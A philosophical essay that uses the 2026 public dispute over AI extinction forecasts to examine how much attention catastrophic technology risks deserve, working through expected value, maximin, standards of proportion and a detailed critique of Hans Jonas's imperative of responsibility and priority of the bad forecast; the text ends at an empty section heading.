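# Are catastrophic technology risks given too much attention relative to benefits? Precaution and the heuristic of fear

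## The dispute and what proportionate attention would mean

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI systems act as their makers intend, put the chance of that happening within ten years above 10%, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%, according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. By early October the writer Philip Ball had argued in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story on the public.

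The quarrel is part of an older debate in ethics and public policy about whether people give the catastrophic dangers of technology too much attention relative to its benefits. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that a credible forecast of disaster should outrank a forecast of success when the stakes are very high. Many treaties and laws now contain a precautionary principle, a rule that permits or requires action against a possible serious harm before scientists have established it. Critics reply that such precaution leads people to exaggerate unlikely disasters and overlook the benefits they lose. Judging whether attention is excessive requires a standard for how much is appropriate, but people on both sides of the 2026 quarrel have mostly argued without naming one.

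### Risk, uncertainty and two rules for choosing

Decision theorists use "risk" for situations where the possible outcomes have reliable probabilities, as in roulette or car insurance, and "uncertainty" for situations where people can list the outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them.

The AI figures look like measures of risk but are probably closer to uncertainty. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse. Yet Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, notes that Hinton also called estimates like his a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities. Huang similarly complained that the figure has no grounding in research. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, calls extinction forecasts "prophecies"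 in the Los Angeles Times article *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold.

All of this is a reason to doubt precise numbers, but not a reason to favour low ones. Huang's 0% is easier to defend than Hinton's 10% because it covers only the years to 2030, but it is also a forecast and needs its own support.

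Where people do have probabilities, the usual tool is expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Suppose a technology carries a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000 and a 90% chance of a gain of 100, in whatever unit one likes (money, lives, years of healthy life). Its expected value is

0.90 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 90 − 10 = 80.

Leaving the technology alone is worth 0, so by this rule one goes ahead.

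Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of going ahead is a loss of 1,000 and the worst outcome of abstaining is 0, so under maximin one abstains. The rule can be applied without probabilities, which makes it attractive under uncertainty. But the answer therefore stays the same even if the chance of the loss is one in a billion, and it also stays the same if the gain is 100,000 instead of 100. It changes only if abstaining could lead to something worse than a loss of 1,000, such as a plague costing 2,000 that the technology would have stopped.

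An existential catastrophe, a term that comes up constantly in the AI case, is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a war that killed half of all people would not qualify if the survivors recovered. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if nobody died. Hubinger's and Hinton's figures look alike, but Hubinger's is for the death of all humans and Hinton's, as Scribner gives it, is for societal collapse.

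Superintelligent AI means a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low, but he worries about a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects predictions of human extinction but still expects superintelligent machines eventually. The argument is therefore mostly about systems that nobody has built yet, which is one reason the probability estimates are so poor.

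### Three kinds of unequal treatment

A person who complains that others "dwell on the dangers" of a technology could have any of these in mind:

- An asymmetry of attention: giving more study, discussion or money to a technology's dangers than to its benefits.
- An asymmetry of weight: counting a possible harm for more in a decision than an equally likely benefit of the same size.
- An asymmetry of proof: asking for less evidence to act on a danger than to accept a claim of safety.

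They often appear together, but they are separable, and much confusion comes from treating an argument for one as an argument for the others.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, explains why he and his company talk mostly about AI's risks. He argues that market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, whereas people's actions can greatly change how likely the risks are. He also says that AI companies sound like propagandists when they talk about how wonderful AI will be. These reasons don't depend on counting a harm for more than an equal benefit, and he thinks most people underestimate AI's upside as well as its risks.

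Amodei does not accept just any evidence of danger either. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complains that some of the loudest voices on AI risk in 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them (Amodei, 2026). Later in 2026 he called for a fairly drastic step himself, a slower pace of improvement in AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he names the speed of progress since the summer as one of two things that convinced him (Amodei, 2026). Readers may doubt that his evidence is good enough, but he does think he has to provide some.

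Giving losses more weight than gains does not require giving them more attention. Suppose a homeowner is offered a fair coin toss. If it lands heads, she wins a second house worth as much to her as the one she has. If it lands tails, she loses the one she has. She may agree that the gain and the loss are the same size and still refuse, because losses count for more with her. But she can refuse in a second, and refusing does not oblige her to keep thinking about homelessness afterwards.

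The effect of giving harms extra weight depends on the numbers. In the example above, the expected loss is 10 and the expected gain is 90. Someone who counts harms double compares 20 with 90 and still goes ahead. Only someone who counts a harm more than nine times as heavily as an equal benefit would reject the technology.

A regulator can require less evidence of danger than of safety even if it gives equal weight to equal losses. Suppose a food agency has one doubtful test result on a batch of cheese. Withdrawing the batch would mean a loss of 50, an outbreak of food poisoning would mean a loss of 1,000, and the agency takes both figures at face value. Withdrawal is then worthwhile whenever the chance of contamination is above 5%, since 5% of 1,000 is 50. The agency will therefore act on a slight suspicion, and will leave the cheese on the shelves only if it is at least 95% sure that the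 cheese is safe. This is simply because wrongly leaving the cheese on sale would do more harm than wrongly withdrawing it. Where wrongful withdrawal would do more harm, as with a medicine that dying patients depend on, the same calculation puts the burden of proof on whoever alleges the danger.

This distinction applies to Huang's objections to the AI warnings. He objects to the standard of proof when he says that the 10% figure is not grounded in science, and to the attention when he says that doom predictions are "hurtful" because they could scare young people away from college. He could be right about one and wrong about the other.

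### Four standards of proportion

Whether a risk gets too much or too little attention depends on the standard used. The dispute involves at least four standards, which can lead to different conclusions about the same case.

#### Expected stakes

One can match attention to the expected stakes, meaning the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The Risks Principle, one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, reflects this view. It calls for planning and mitigation of AI risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, "commensurate with their expected impact".

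Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, asked six AI researchers and philosophers about the principle. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Bart Selman of Cornell University endorsed the reasoning behind it, that even a small probability becomes important when the harm is large enough. Selman added that some part of the research community should take such dangers seriously, but not necessarily everybody, a qualification that tends to be missing from the public version of the argument.

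Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University found the principle too ambiguous. He told Conn that "commensurate" could refer to the probability, the level of damage or the expected utility, and that these can lead to different conclusions. In the running example, the benefit deserves ninety times as much attention as the danger if only probability counts (90% against 1%). If only size counts, the danger deserves ten times as much as the benefit (1,000 against 100). By expected value, the benefit deserves nine times as much as the danger.

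Lin also worried that a huge loss at a tiny probability would "break the math", and gave 0.000001% as an example. His example is milder than he suggests if one counts only people now alive. That chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths, which is serious but hardly outweighs every other concern. The expected loss starts to outweigh other concerns when one also counts all the people who would otherwise have been born later.

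#### The good that further attention would do

Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, complained instead that the Asilomar wording leaves out tractability, or whether effort makes any difference. He told Conn that attention should be proportional to "the expected usefulness of the attention". A smaller risk can deserve more attention than a larger one if nobody can make much progress on the larger one. Amodei uses the same reasoning when he says that people's actions can affect the risks of AI, while many of the benefits will come regardless.

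"Proportional" is slightly imprecise, though. Someone with a free hour should spend it where it adds most. The easy discoveries usually come early, so additional hours on one problem gradually achieve less, and at some point the next hour does more good elsewhere. So a danger may deserve a great deal of attention in total, but no more than it already gets.

Attention to a risk can also do harm. Marcus argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more with every alarm. This is hard to establish, since investors had many other reasons to bet on AI. But if he is even partly right, some warnings have increased the danger they were about, and anyone who judges attention by its results should want fewer such warnings, however grave the danger.

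#### What is fitting

Judging attention by expected stakes or by usefulness treats it as something to invest. Attention can also be a response that its object merits. When a friend is dying and no treatment is left, thinking about her won't improve her chances, but a person who stopped thinking about her for that reason would be making some kind of mistake. In the same sense, fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and hope when a good outcome is possible.

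By this standard, whether an alarm is correct depends on its accuracy, not on whether it produces good laws or makes people miserable. Huang's point about missing evidence is therefore relevant to whether fear of AI is fitting, but his point about hurt is not.

Ball raises an objection of this kind, and he thinks the real counter-argument concerns how the claims are framed, not how probable they are. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are dangerous because they are works of genius, and that the public has learned to respond with awe. The Los Angeles Times column similarly concludes that the people who run AI systems need watching more than the systems do. On either account, people are focusing on the wrong thing, and halving the number of headlines would not fix that.

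Fittingness is a limited guide because it yields no quantities. It implies that indifference to an existential catastrophe would be wrong, but a ministry with forty staff to assign will need another way to divide them.

#### A fair share among competing harms

The remaining standard is based on who has a claim on attention. According to the Los Angeles Times column, extinction warnings distract from harms that the AI industry is producing now, such as job losses and environmental damage from large data centres. Dan Weld of the University of Washington had made a similar point to Conn nine years earlier. He endorsed the Risks Principle but worried that general AI was drawing attention away from narrower systems that would cause trouble much sooner. His example was Knight Capital's automated trading system, which lost $440 million in forty-five minutes, whereas AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing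 program, was far more intelligent and had hurt nobody.

Some of this argument is about usefulness. Weld wanted more work on machine learning systems that can explain their decisions, partly because people would need such explanations before they could trust any general AI. But some of it is about fairness. If attention simply follows expected stakes, one enormous danger can take nearly all of it, and workers who are losing their jobs have no grounds for complaint. On a fair-share view they do have grounds, because everyone who faces a serious harm is owed some attention, even when the same hours would be expected to do more good elsewhere.

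The complaint is persuasive only where attention is scarce, as on a front page, which has room for one lead story. Research funding and public interest can grow more easily, and an alarm about one AI danger may bring readers and money to the others. It is also not obvious what share of attention is fair, since it could depend on the number of people affected, how badly each suffers or how long they have been ignored.

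It is also unclear whether missing out on a benefit gives someone a claim to attention. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a late cure harms the patients who die waiting, they are due a share of it too, and the standard no longer favours warnings over promises.

### The same numbers, opposite verdicts

Expected stakes and usefulness can be compared directly, because both yield figures. The Asilomar principle covers only risks, but expected stakes can be calculated for gains as well as losses. The technology in the earlier example has a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000 and a 90% chance of a gain of 100. The danger therefore has expected stakes of 10 and the benefit has 90, so the benefit deserves nine times the attention.

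Suppose a government has a thousand hours of research to spend on either the danger or the benefit. Spending them on the danger would cut its chance from 1% to 0.8%. Spending them on the benefit would raise its chance by only 0.1 percentage points, because companies that expect to profit are already working hard on it.

| | Danger | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Size | loss of 1,000 | gain of 100 |
| Chance now | 1% | 90% |
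| Expected stakes | 10 | 90 |
| Chance after 1,000 hours | 0.8% | 90.1% |
| Good done by the hours | 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 |

The hours do twenty times as much good on the danger, so they should be spent there. Two people could agree on every figure in the table and still disagree about whether the danger gets too much attention.

Both verdicts depend on the inputs. The verdict from expected stakes reverses if the chance of the loss exceeds 9% or its size exceeds 9,000. Changing the estimated chance from 1% to 10% is therefore enough to reverse it, and the estimates in the 2026 dispute differ by more than that. The assumed size is even more doubtful for an existential catastrophe, since few people would call the end of humanity only ten times as bad as an ordinary technological benefit is good. If Amodei is right that most people underestimate the upside, the benefit's assumed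 value of 100 is also too low.

Whether time is more useful spent on the danger or the benefit depends on how much it can change the probability of each. If a thousand hours would cut the chance of the danger by less than 0.01 percentage points, they do more good on the benefit. The advantage of working on the danger can also disappear once enough people have worked on it. The first thousand hours lower its chance from 1% to 0.8%, but if a later thousand only lower it from 0.8% to 0.79%, they are worth 0.1, no more than the same time spent on the benefit.

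The verdict would also change for a benefit that markets do not supply. Suppose the gain of 100 comes from a medicine for patients who cannot pay for it. No company is racing to make it, so its chance of arriving is 50% rather than 90%, and a thousand hours of public effort would raise that to 60%. The hours are now worth 10, five times what they achieve against the danger. By that standard the benefit deserves more attention than before, although it deserves less by the standard of expected stakes, which have fallen from 90 to 50. Amodei says only that "many (not all)" of AI's benefits will come through market forces, and his case for talking mainly about risks is weakest for the benefits that will not.

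The table also leaves out any effect that work on the danger has on the benefit. If the warnings lead to delays or bans that lower the chance of the benefit from 90% to 88%, the loss is 2, which cancels everything the attention achieved.

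## Jonas's imperative of responsibility and the priority of the bad forecast

Hans Jonas thought the end of humanity did not belong in a calculation like the one above, even as a very large loss with a small probability, because no generation has the right to gamble with humanity's existence.

Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-Jewish philosopher who studied under Edmund Husserl, Martin Heidegger and Rudolf Bultmann (Nielsen-Sikora, *Ist das „Prinzip Verantwortung“ noch aktuell?*, 2015). He left Germany after the Nazis took power and, according to Wiese, vowed to return only as a soldier of a conquering army. The Nazis murdered his mother. He never forgave Heidegger for supporting them, and Chernilo, in *Responsibility* (2017), reads much of Jonas's philosophy as an answer to Heidegger's. By the late 1960s he was a professor in New York and had turned to the ethics of technology and medicine.

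Jonas's main work on responsibility, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, was published in 1979 and appeared in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Much of it is difficult metaphysics, but it came out just as Germans were becoming alarmed about pollution and nuclear war. The environmental movement adopted it as a standard work, although Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas’ Ethik der Verantwortung*, notes that the movement read it selectively. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, quotes Jonas's recollection that members of every party invoked his name in the Bundestag, and that the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats each refused to let the other claim him. Later writers treat the book as a philosophical source of the precautionary principle.

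### Why Jonas thought the older ethics was not enough

Jonas had worked out the core of the argument seven years before the book, in a lecture called *Technology and Responsibility* (1972). He starts from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. In it, people plough the earth year after year and take fish from the sea, but the earth never tires and the sea never empties. Jonas thinks this was roughly true for most of history. People could ruin a city but not nature as a whole, so they had no reason to think they were responsible for it.

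Ethics therefore dealt with how people treat one another, and mostly with people close by. Jonas lists familiar maxims, such as loving one's neighbour and never treating another person merely as a means. They all concern people who are alive at the same time and have some dealings with each other. Following them requires little knowledge. Kant held that an ordinary person needs no science to know their duty. Nobody was blamed for the remote effects of a well-meant and well-considered act.

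Modern technology has extended the reach of action far beyond this. Its effects spread over the whole planet and into the distant future, and people often cannot reverse them. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions that its predecessors have already altered, and experience becomes a poor guide. Technology can even change human beings themselves. In 1972, Jonas gave the examples of slowing ageing, controlling behaviour with drugs or brain electrodes, and redesigning human genes.

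Jonas writes that "predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge" that gives people their power. A chemist can know how to make a refrigerant without knowing what it will do to the ozone layer fifty years later. Jonas concludes that people have a duty to find out as much as they can about long-term effects, and that because they will never find out enough, their ignorance is itself a reason for restraint.

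Jonas's history is too simple. People did irreversible damage centuries before modern industry, when Polynesian settlers hunted the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless bird, to extinction. But his argument only requires that people can now do irreversible damage on the scale of all humanity, and nuclear weapons are probably enough to establish that.

The step from ignorance to restraint is weaker. If people cannot foresee what a new technology will do, they cannot foresee what will happen without it either. A new strain of wheat might cause some unknown harm, but refusing it might lead to a famine. Ignorance favours restraint only if the unforeseen effects of acting tend to be worse, or harder to undo, than those of holding back. Jonas argues for this claim separately when he defends the priority of the bad forecast.

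Jonas also argued that elected governments answer to people who exist now, and that "the non-existent has no lobby". He doubted whether representative government could cope, which later exposed him to the charge of authoritarianism.

### The imperative

If actions can now affect whether there will be people at all, Jonas argues, ethics needs a rule about that. He words it in four ways:

- Whatever you do must have effects "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".
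- Act so that those effects are "not destructive of the future possibility of such life".
- "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth."
- Include "the future wholeness of Man" among the things you will when you choose.

Jonas presents these as versions of one imperative, but they don't demand quite the same thing. A government can obey the two prohibitions by doing nothing dangerous. The last wording seems to require more, since someone who wills the future wholeness of humanity will also protect it from dangers they did not create, such as asteroids.

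Jonas contrasts his rule with Kant's categorical imperative, which tells each person to act only on principles that he could will as a law for everybody. Kant's test is about consistency, and somebody who wants one splendid century for those now alive and then no more people is not contradicting himself, however appalling the wish. Jonas accepts this and says that his own imperative can also be broken without contradiction. His imperative applies to the real effects of what societies do collectively, and he addresses it to public policy more than to private conduct.

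Jonas says that the series of generations ought to continue "even with a persistent preponderance of unhappiness over happiness", so his rule is not about producing as much happiness as possible. Someone who only added up happiness and misery would conclude that such a series should end. A common reason for giving extinction enormous weight is that it would prevent an enormous number of good lives, but Jonas gives it absolute weight without counting those lives.

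The word "genuine" means that the imperative requires more than survival. In a passage included in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018), a teaching sheet with extracts from the German edition, Jonas says that ethics must guard the integrity of the human being as well as physical survival. This makes the imperative broader but also much more disputable. Nearly everyone would agree that a nuclear war that left nobody alive would violate it, but a drug that stopped ageing would be more contentious. Jonas reasons that a world without death would have to be almost without births, and therefore without people who see things for the first time. He suspects that mortality may be good for the species, while admitting that he is biased. Many people would regard the same drug as one of the greatest benefits technology could bring. If "genuine" covers cases like this, then whether something is a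 catastrophe or a benefit depends on a contested view of what human beings should be like.

The wording also leaves out probability. "Compatible with" is clear enough for an action that would certainly end humanity, but dangerous actions usually only risk doing so. Jonas handles these uncertain cases with the bad-forecast rule and the argument about wagers.

### Why there ought to be people

Jonas needs a reason for the imperative, since consistency does not provide one. Theis quotes him conceding that what does not exist has no claim to exist. Jonas adds that a duty towards it is hard to justify in theory, and perhaps impossible without religion. In the book he nevertheless tries to justify it without religion, starting from biology.

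#### From living things to obligations

A hammer's purpose belongs to whoever makes or uses it, but a living thing has purposes of its own. When a cat stalks a mouse, the hunger behind the stalking is the cat's own, whether or not the cat has a plan in mind. Even the simplest organism keeps itself alive by constantly taking in and replacing matter. Chernilo reports that Jonas calls this its "continuous achievement". If the organism stops, it ceases to exist, so unlike a stone, it has an existence that matters to it in a minimal sense.

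Jonas then argues that because people have purposes that affect what they do, and people evolved within nature, purposes in some form must run through nature. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* stresses that he does not mean conscious purposes. Young, in *Hans Jonas*, puts the conclusion more strongly, as a "volition" in nature towards the evolution of conscious life, from which Jonas derives the rule that human existence must never be at stake.

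He next claims that a world with purposes is better than one without, and that having purposes is good in itself. He defends this partly by arguing that anyone who disputes the value of purposes is pursuing a purpose in doing so, which Chernilo quotes him as calling "a purpose-denying purpose".

Jonas argues that when something good that can perish comes within a person's power, that person has a duty towards it. His model is the newborn child, who can do nothing for itself and offers nothing in return, yet anyone in a position to feed it can see that he ought to. According to the Center for Humans and Nature, Jonas treats this as the pattern for responsibility towards all life. Most accounts of justice are about people who can benefit or harm each other, but future generations can do nothing for the present one. Jonas uses the infant to argue that responsibility doesn't depend on exchange.

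Lastly, Jonas argues that responsibility requires there to be beings who can bear it. An essay in *Philosophy World Democracy* quotes him as saying that responsibility obliges whoever bears it "to enable the existence of future bearers". He does not think anybody was obliged to bring humanity into existence. In his view, the obligation arose only once there were beings who could take responsibility.

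#### Can an "ought" follow from what is?

Philosophers commonly object that facts alone never imply duties. Organisms strive to stay alive, but it does not follow that they ought to stay alive unless one adds the premise that whatever strives to live ought to live.

Jonas replies that the objection assumes a nature without values. If nature contains only matter in motion, no duty follows from describing it, but the claim that it contains nothing else is itself metaphysical. In a lecture handout on Jonas, Schmidt similarly says that the strict separation of facts and values itself rests on value judgments and that the objection is therefore circular.

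This shows that Jonas's critics make assumptions too, but it doesn't establish his. Something can be good for an organism without being good. A malaria parasite's existence matters to the parasite in the same sense that a cat's matters to the cat, yet few people infer that anyone ought to preserve the parasite. Pointing out that people who deny the value of purposes have a purpose in doing so doesn't establish Jonas's view either, because someone who argues that most purposes are worthless can value his own argument and still be right about the rest. Biologists also explain how conscious animals evolved through variation and selection, without appealing to any tendency in nature to produce them.

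Even if every living purpose did have value, it would not follow that humanity must continue. Human beings destroy many other living things, and one could argue that nature's purposes would be better served without them. Jonas avoids this conclusion by ranking human beings above other creatures because they can take responsibility. That may be right, but it is a judgment about the worth of responsibility and does not follow from the facts of metabolism. Chernilo, who is largely sympathetic, finds something "rather naive, indeed troubling" in Jonas's direct appeal to nature.

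Jonas's example of the infant is more persuasive than the biology behind it. Someone who sees a starving baby and asks for a proof that he should feed it has not understood the situation. But the example works just as well for a reader who thinks that all values come from human beings. One can also argue for duties to the future in another way. Burckhart (2012), in *Ethik der Verantwortung*, approaches the problem from Karl-Otto Apel's discourse ethics, which grounds norms in reasoned discussion that takes account of everyone's interests. Chernilo notes that Jonas thought the practical urgency mattered more than agreement on foundations. So a reader can reject Jonas's philosophy of nature and keep most of the imperative, though probably not its absolute form.

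#### Are people who never exist wronged?

Suppose that everybody now alive agreed to have no more children and lived out comfortable lives. No later generation would exist to suffer from the decision, so it is hard to say who would have a complaint.

Jonas concedes that possible people have no claim to exist, and he holds that the duty to ensure that there are human beings is not owed to them. People owe it to humanity as such, or to the continued presence of responsibility in the world. The infant is an imperfect model for this duty because the infant already exists, whereas a couple who decide against having children are not neglecting anyone. Jonas needs a duty that falls on humanity collectively, even though few individuals would break it by staying childless, and such a duty is less obvious than the duty to feed a baby.

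Much of the imperative does not depend on settling this objection. If a government buries nuclear waste in leaky drums, the people who drink the water in two hundred years will be real people with a legitimate complaint, whoever they turn out to be. And in nearly every scenario people fear, a catastrophe that ended humanity would kill billions of people alive at the time. The objection has full force only against Jonas's claim that extinction is worse than all these deaths and injuries combined, so much worse that no benefit could compensate for it. He relies on that claim when he refuses to weigh the existence of humanity against anything else.

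### The priority of the bad forecast

New technologies usually come with both hopeful and gloomy forecasts, and often nobody can tell which are more accurate. Jonas thought this uncertainty threatened to make his ethics useless, since anyone could answer a gloomy forecast with a cheerful one. His solution, in the German text that Gabriel reprints, was the principle that people should listen more to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of salvation. Nielsen-Sikora gives the rule in Latin as *in dubio pro malo*, roughly "when in doubt, assume the worse".

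Jonas's priority of the bad forecast is a rule for deciding under uncertainty when the stakes are very high, not a claim that bad forecasts are more likely to be true. One of his reasons in *The Imperative of Responsibility* is a comparison with evolution, which moves in small steps. Most changes to an organism are failures, but each does little damage, and no single one puts everything at risk. Large technological projects change a great deal at once, so a mistake can be correspondingly large.

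As a claim about biology, this gives evolution too much credit, since evolution has no foresight and the great majority of species have died out. But trial and error works only if somebody survives the errors. Engineers have made flying very safe largely by studying crashes, which they could not have done if the first crash had killed everyone on Earth. People have to take warnings about dangers of that kind seriously before any accident has happened.

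Technical developments also gain a momentum of their own. People are fairly free to decide whether to take the first step, but afterwards they build industries and habits around the technology, and new problems arise that only more of it seems to solve. As Jonas says in the lecture, "If nothing succeeds like success, nothing also entraps like success." If he is right about momentum, people often cannot stop when a doubtful innovation turns out badly, despite the usual reassurance that they can, and they should take warnings most seriously at the beginning, when the evidence is thinnest.

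This momentum varies in strength, though. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though refrigerators and spray cans worldwide relied on them. Momentum is therefore a reason to listen to warnings early in proportion to how hard the particular technology would be to reverse, but not to treat every first step as the last free choice.

Jonas's remaining reason concerns what people stand to lose. Evolution has given human beings capacities that include the ability to tell true from false and to take responsibility. Anyone who proposes to improve humanity by some drastic intervention has to rely on these capacities to judge what would be an improvement, so he cannot consistently regard them as worthless. Each generation inherits them and should pass them on, and none may gamble with them. This reason is the most important of the three for Jonas's argument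 because it rules out risking some losses whatever the odds, while the other two show only that mistakes may be large and hard to reverse.

The technology in the earlier example has a 90% chance of a gain of 100 and a 1% chance of a loss of 1,000. If the loss is the collapse of an industry, Jonas's rule doesn't apply, and one may go ahead because the expected value is 80. If the loss is the end of humanity, a credible forecast of it is enough reason to refuse, even if the gain were 100,000. Maximin would reject the technology in both cases, whereas Jonas keeps his rule for threats to humanity's existence or to what makes people human.

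He therefore requires less proof for predictions of disaster than for predictions of success, since a credible possibility is enough to act on only in the case of disaster. He also gives possible disasters vastly more weight than possible benefits. Neither position implies that newspapers or research funders should devote most of their attention to disasters, although Jonas separately says that people have a duty to seek out fear of what may happen to future generations.

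Jonas leaves a serious gap about how credible a forecast has to be. He sets no numerical threshold, and he could hardly do so, since his rule is for cases without reliable probabilities. If any conceivable disaster counts as credible, one person can veto anything by imagining a disaster, but if only probable disasters count, the rule adds little to ordinary prudence.

Past warnings don't settle much about whether alarmists deserve a hearing either. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas as saying that a "prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things turned out fine. This is fair when the warning led people to fix the problem, but too generous when everybody ignored it and the disaster still failed to arrive. Cases of the second kind can help show whether alarmists deserve a hearing, because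 the failed forecast did no good.

### The wager

Jonas compares action under uncertainty to gambling and asks what a person may stake. Almost every action risks something that belongs to other people. A man who drives to work risks the lives of pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a strict ban on staking what is not one's own would forbid him to drive. Jonas accepts that people may risk some of other people's interests, provided they don't do it frivolously.

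Jonas rules out staking everything that other people have, including their lives, for selfish ends. In a passage that Gabriel reprints, he allows that doing so may sometimes be justified for the sake of the people at risk, but only to avert the greatest evil and never to bring about the greatest good.

Suppose an island's government can go to war with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance that everyone on the island dies. Jonas's principle allows it to fight if an invader is about to enslave the population and victory would keep them free. The principle does not allow it to fight if the island is safe and victory would make everyone rich, even though the same lives are at risk at the same odds.

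Expected-value calculations lead to the same conclusions as Jonas's in some cases. Let ordinary free life count as 0, the death of everyone as −1,000 and slavery as −900. Fighting the invader carries a 40% chance that everyone dies, so its expected value is 0.4 × −1,000 = −400. That is better than −900, so the government should fight. In the war for riches, fighting is worth −400 plus 60% of the value of the riches, and peace is worth 0. If the riches are worth 300, the war is a mistake. If they are worth more than about 667, the war has a higher expected value than peace, but Jonas would forbid it even if they were worth 10,000.

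His reason is that people can live without the supreme good but cannot live with the supreme evil. A population that misses out on great riches still has a life it can value and further chances to improve it, while one that loses everything has neither. This seems right for people who are already reasonably well off. It is much less convincing for people whose present life is itself the evil, and for them it is hard to distinguish averting an evil from gaining a good.

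Jonas's text, as Gabriel reprints it, partly allows for this. He says that the great ventures of technology do not qualify for the exception, because people undertake them for constant improvement or, at the most ambitious, for a paradise on earth, and not to save what exists or remove what is unbearable. This implies that removing the unbearable would be a legitimate aim. But the passage describes technology one-sidedly. Amodei's father died before the cure for his disease arrived, and an earlier cure would have rescued a patient like him. At least for the people they are supposed to help, many medical technologies have the sort of aim that Jonas thinks can justify great risks.

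Claremont Review of Books quotes Jonas as ruling that neither the existence nor the essence of humanity may ever become "a stake in the hazards of action". The island's government risks a great deal, but there would still be people elsewhere if it lost, whereas the loss of humanity would leave nobody to learn from the mistake or take responsibility for anything. Even if a person owns his life and may risk it, no generation owns humanity in that way. The present generation received it from others and would be gambling with something it only holds in trust. Critics have compared this argument to Pascal's wager, since in both an unlimited stake outweighs every finite one.

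### When refusing is also dangerous

The ban is simple as long as refusing a technology is safe, but some technologies both protect and endanger humanity. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid large enough to kill everyone and put the chance of a collision at 5%. A mission to push it away might go wrong, but it would lower the chance of a collision to 1%.

Both choices now come with a credible forecast of doom, so the rule of preferring the bad forecast to the good one doesn't help. Read literally, the ban on staking humanity forbids the mission, because the mission has a 1% chance of ending the human race. One could try to defend the literal reading by pointing out that Jonas speaks of the hazards of action, and that waiting is not an action.

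That reading fits badly with the rest of Jonas's philosophy. His model of responsibility is the parent of a newborn, and a parent who does nothing lets the child die. Chernilo quotes him as holding that the capacity for responsibility is enough to create the duty to have it. A society that could deflect the asteroid but let it fall would fail humanity in the same way. The fourth wording of the imperative, on willing the future wholeness of humanity, also supports a duty to act. So does a passage reprinted by Gabriel in which Jonas calls for an ethics of preservation and prevention instead of one of progress and perfection, since deflecting an asteroid is a form of prevention.

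His argument about wagers gives more direct grounds for permitting the mission. He excludes technology's great ventures because they aim at improvement and not at rescue, and this reason does not apply to a mission whose whole purpose is rescue. The most coherent interpretation is therefore that Jonas permits the mission and probably requires it. On this interpretation, the ban forbids risking humanity's existence for any other good. When humanity's existence is at risk whatever people do, they should choose the course that endangers it least.

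This is a reasonable rule, but it brings back the probabilities that Jonas hoped to avoid. Appealing to the size of the loss doesn't remove the need for them. The Center for Humans and Nature reports that he regards the end of humanity as an infinite loss, and 1% of an infinite loss is no smaller than 5% of one, so expected value cannot distinguish the two options. One has to compare the chances themselves, 1% against 5%, and in less simple cases nobody will know them.

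The answer can also change if the defence is permanent. Suppose that no dangerous asteroid is in sight, and a government proposes a fleet of rockets that could redirect any asteroid at short notice. Suppose also that the fleet would eliminate a one-in-a-million chance, over the next century, of a natural collision that ends humanity, but would create a one-in-100,000 chance that someone steers an asteroid into the Earth, by mistake or from malice. On these invented figures, the defence would be ten times as dangerous as the threat. Jonas's imperative would then count against the fleet, though not against telescopes, which can only find asteroids. The government could still build a rocket once it knew of an asteroid to deflect.

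Pandemics are harder for Jonas, because most of them do not threaten the whole species. Suppose research on dangerous viruses would save ten million lives by preparing vaccines in advance, but carried a one-in-a-million chance that a virus would escape and kill everyone. The expected loss is 8,000 lives if we count only the eight billion people now alive, far fewer than the ten million saved. Jonas must still forbid the research if the escape counts as a credible forecast. The ten million deaths would be a terrible evil, but humanity would survive them, so preventing them cannot justify risking humanity's existence. He could permit the research only if the pandemic it guarded against might itself end humanity and the research made human extinction less likely overall.

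Permission to take such a risk therefore depends on what the technology is supposed to prevent, which its promoters have strong reason to exaggerate. They can present the same new kind of power station as an improvement, by promising cheap electricity, or as a rescue, by promising to prevent the collapse of civilisation. To apply Jonas's exception honestly, one would have to demand as much evidence for the disaster the technology is supposed to prevent as for the one it might cause, and then check whether something less dangerous would also prevent it.

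## The heuristic of fear: what fear can teach and where it misleads

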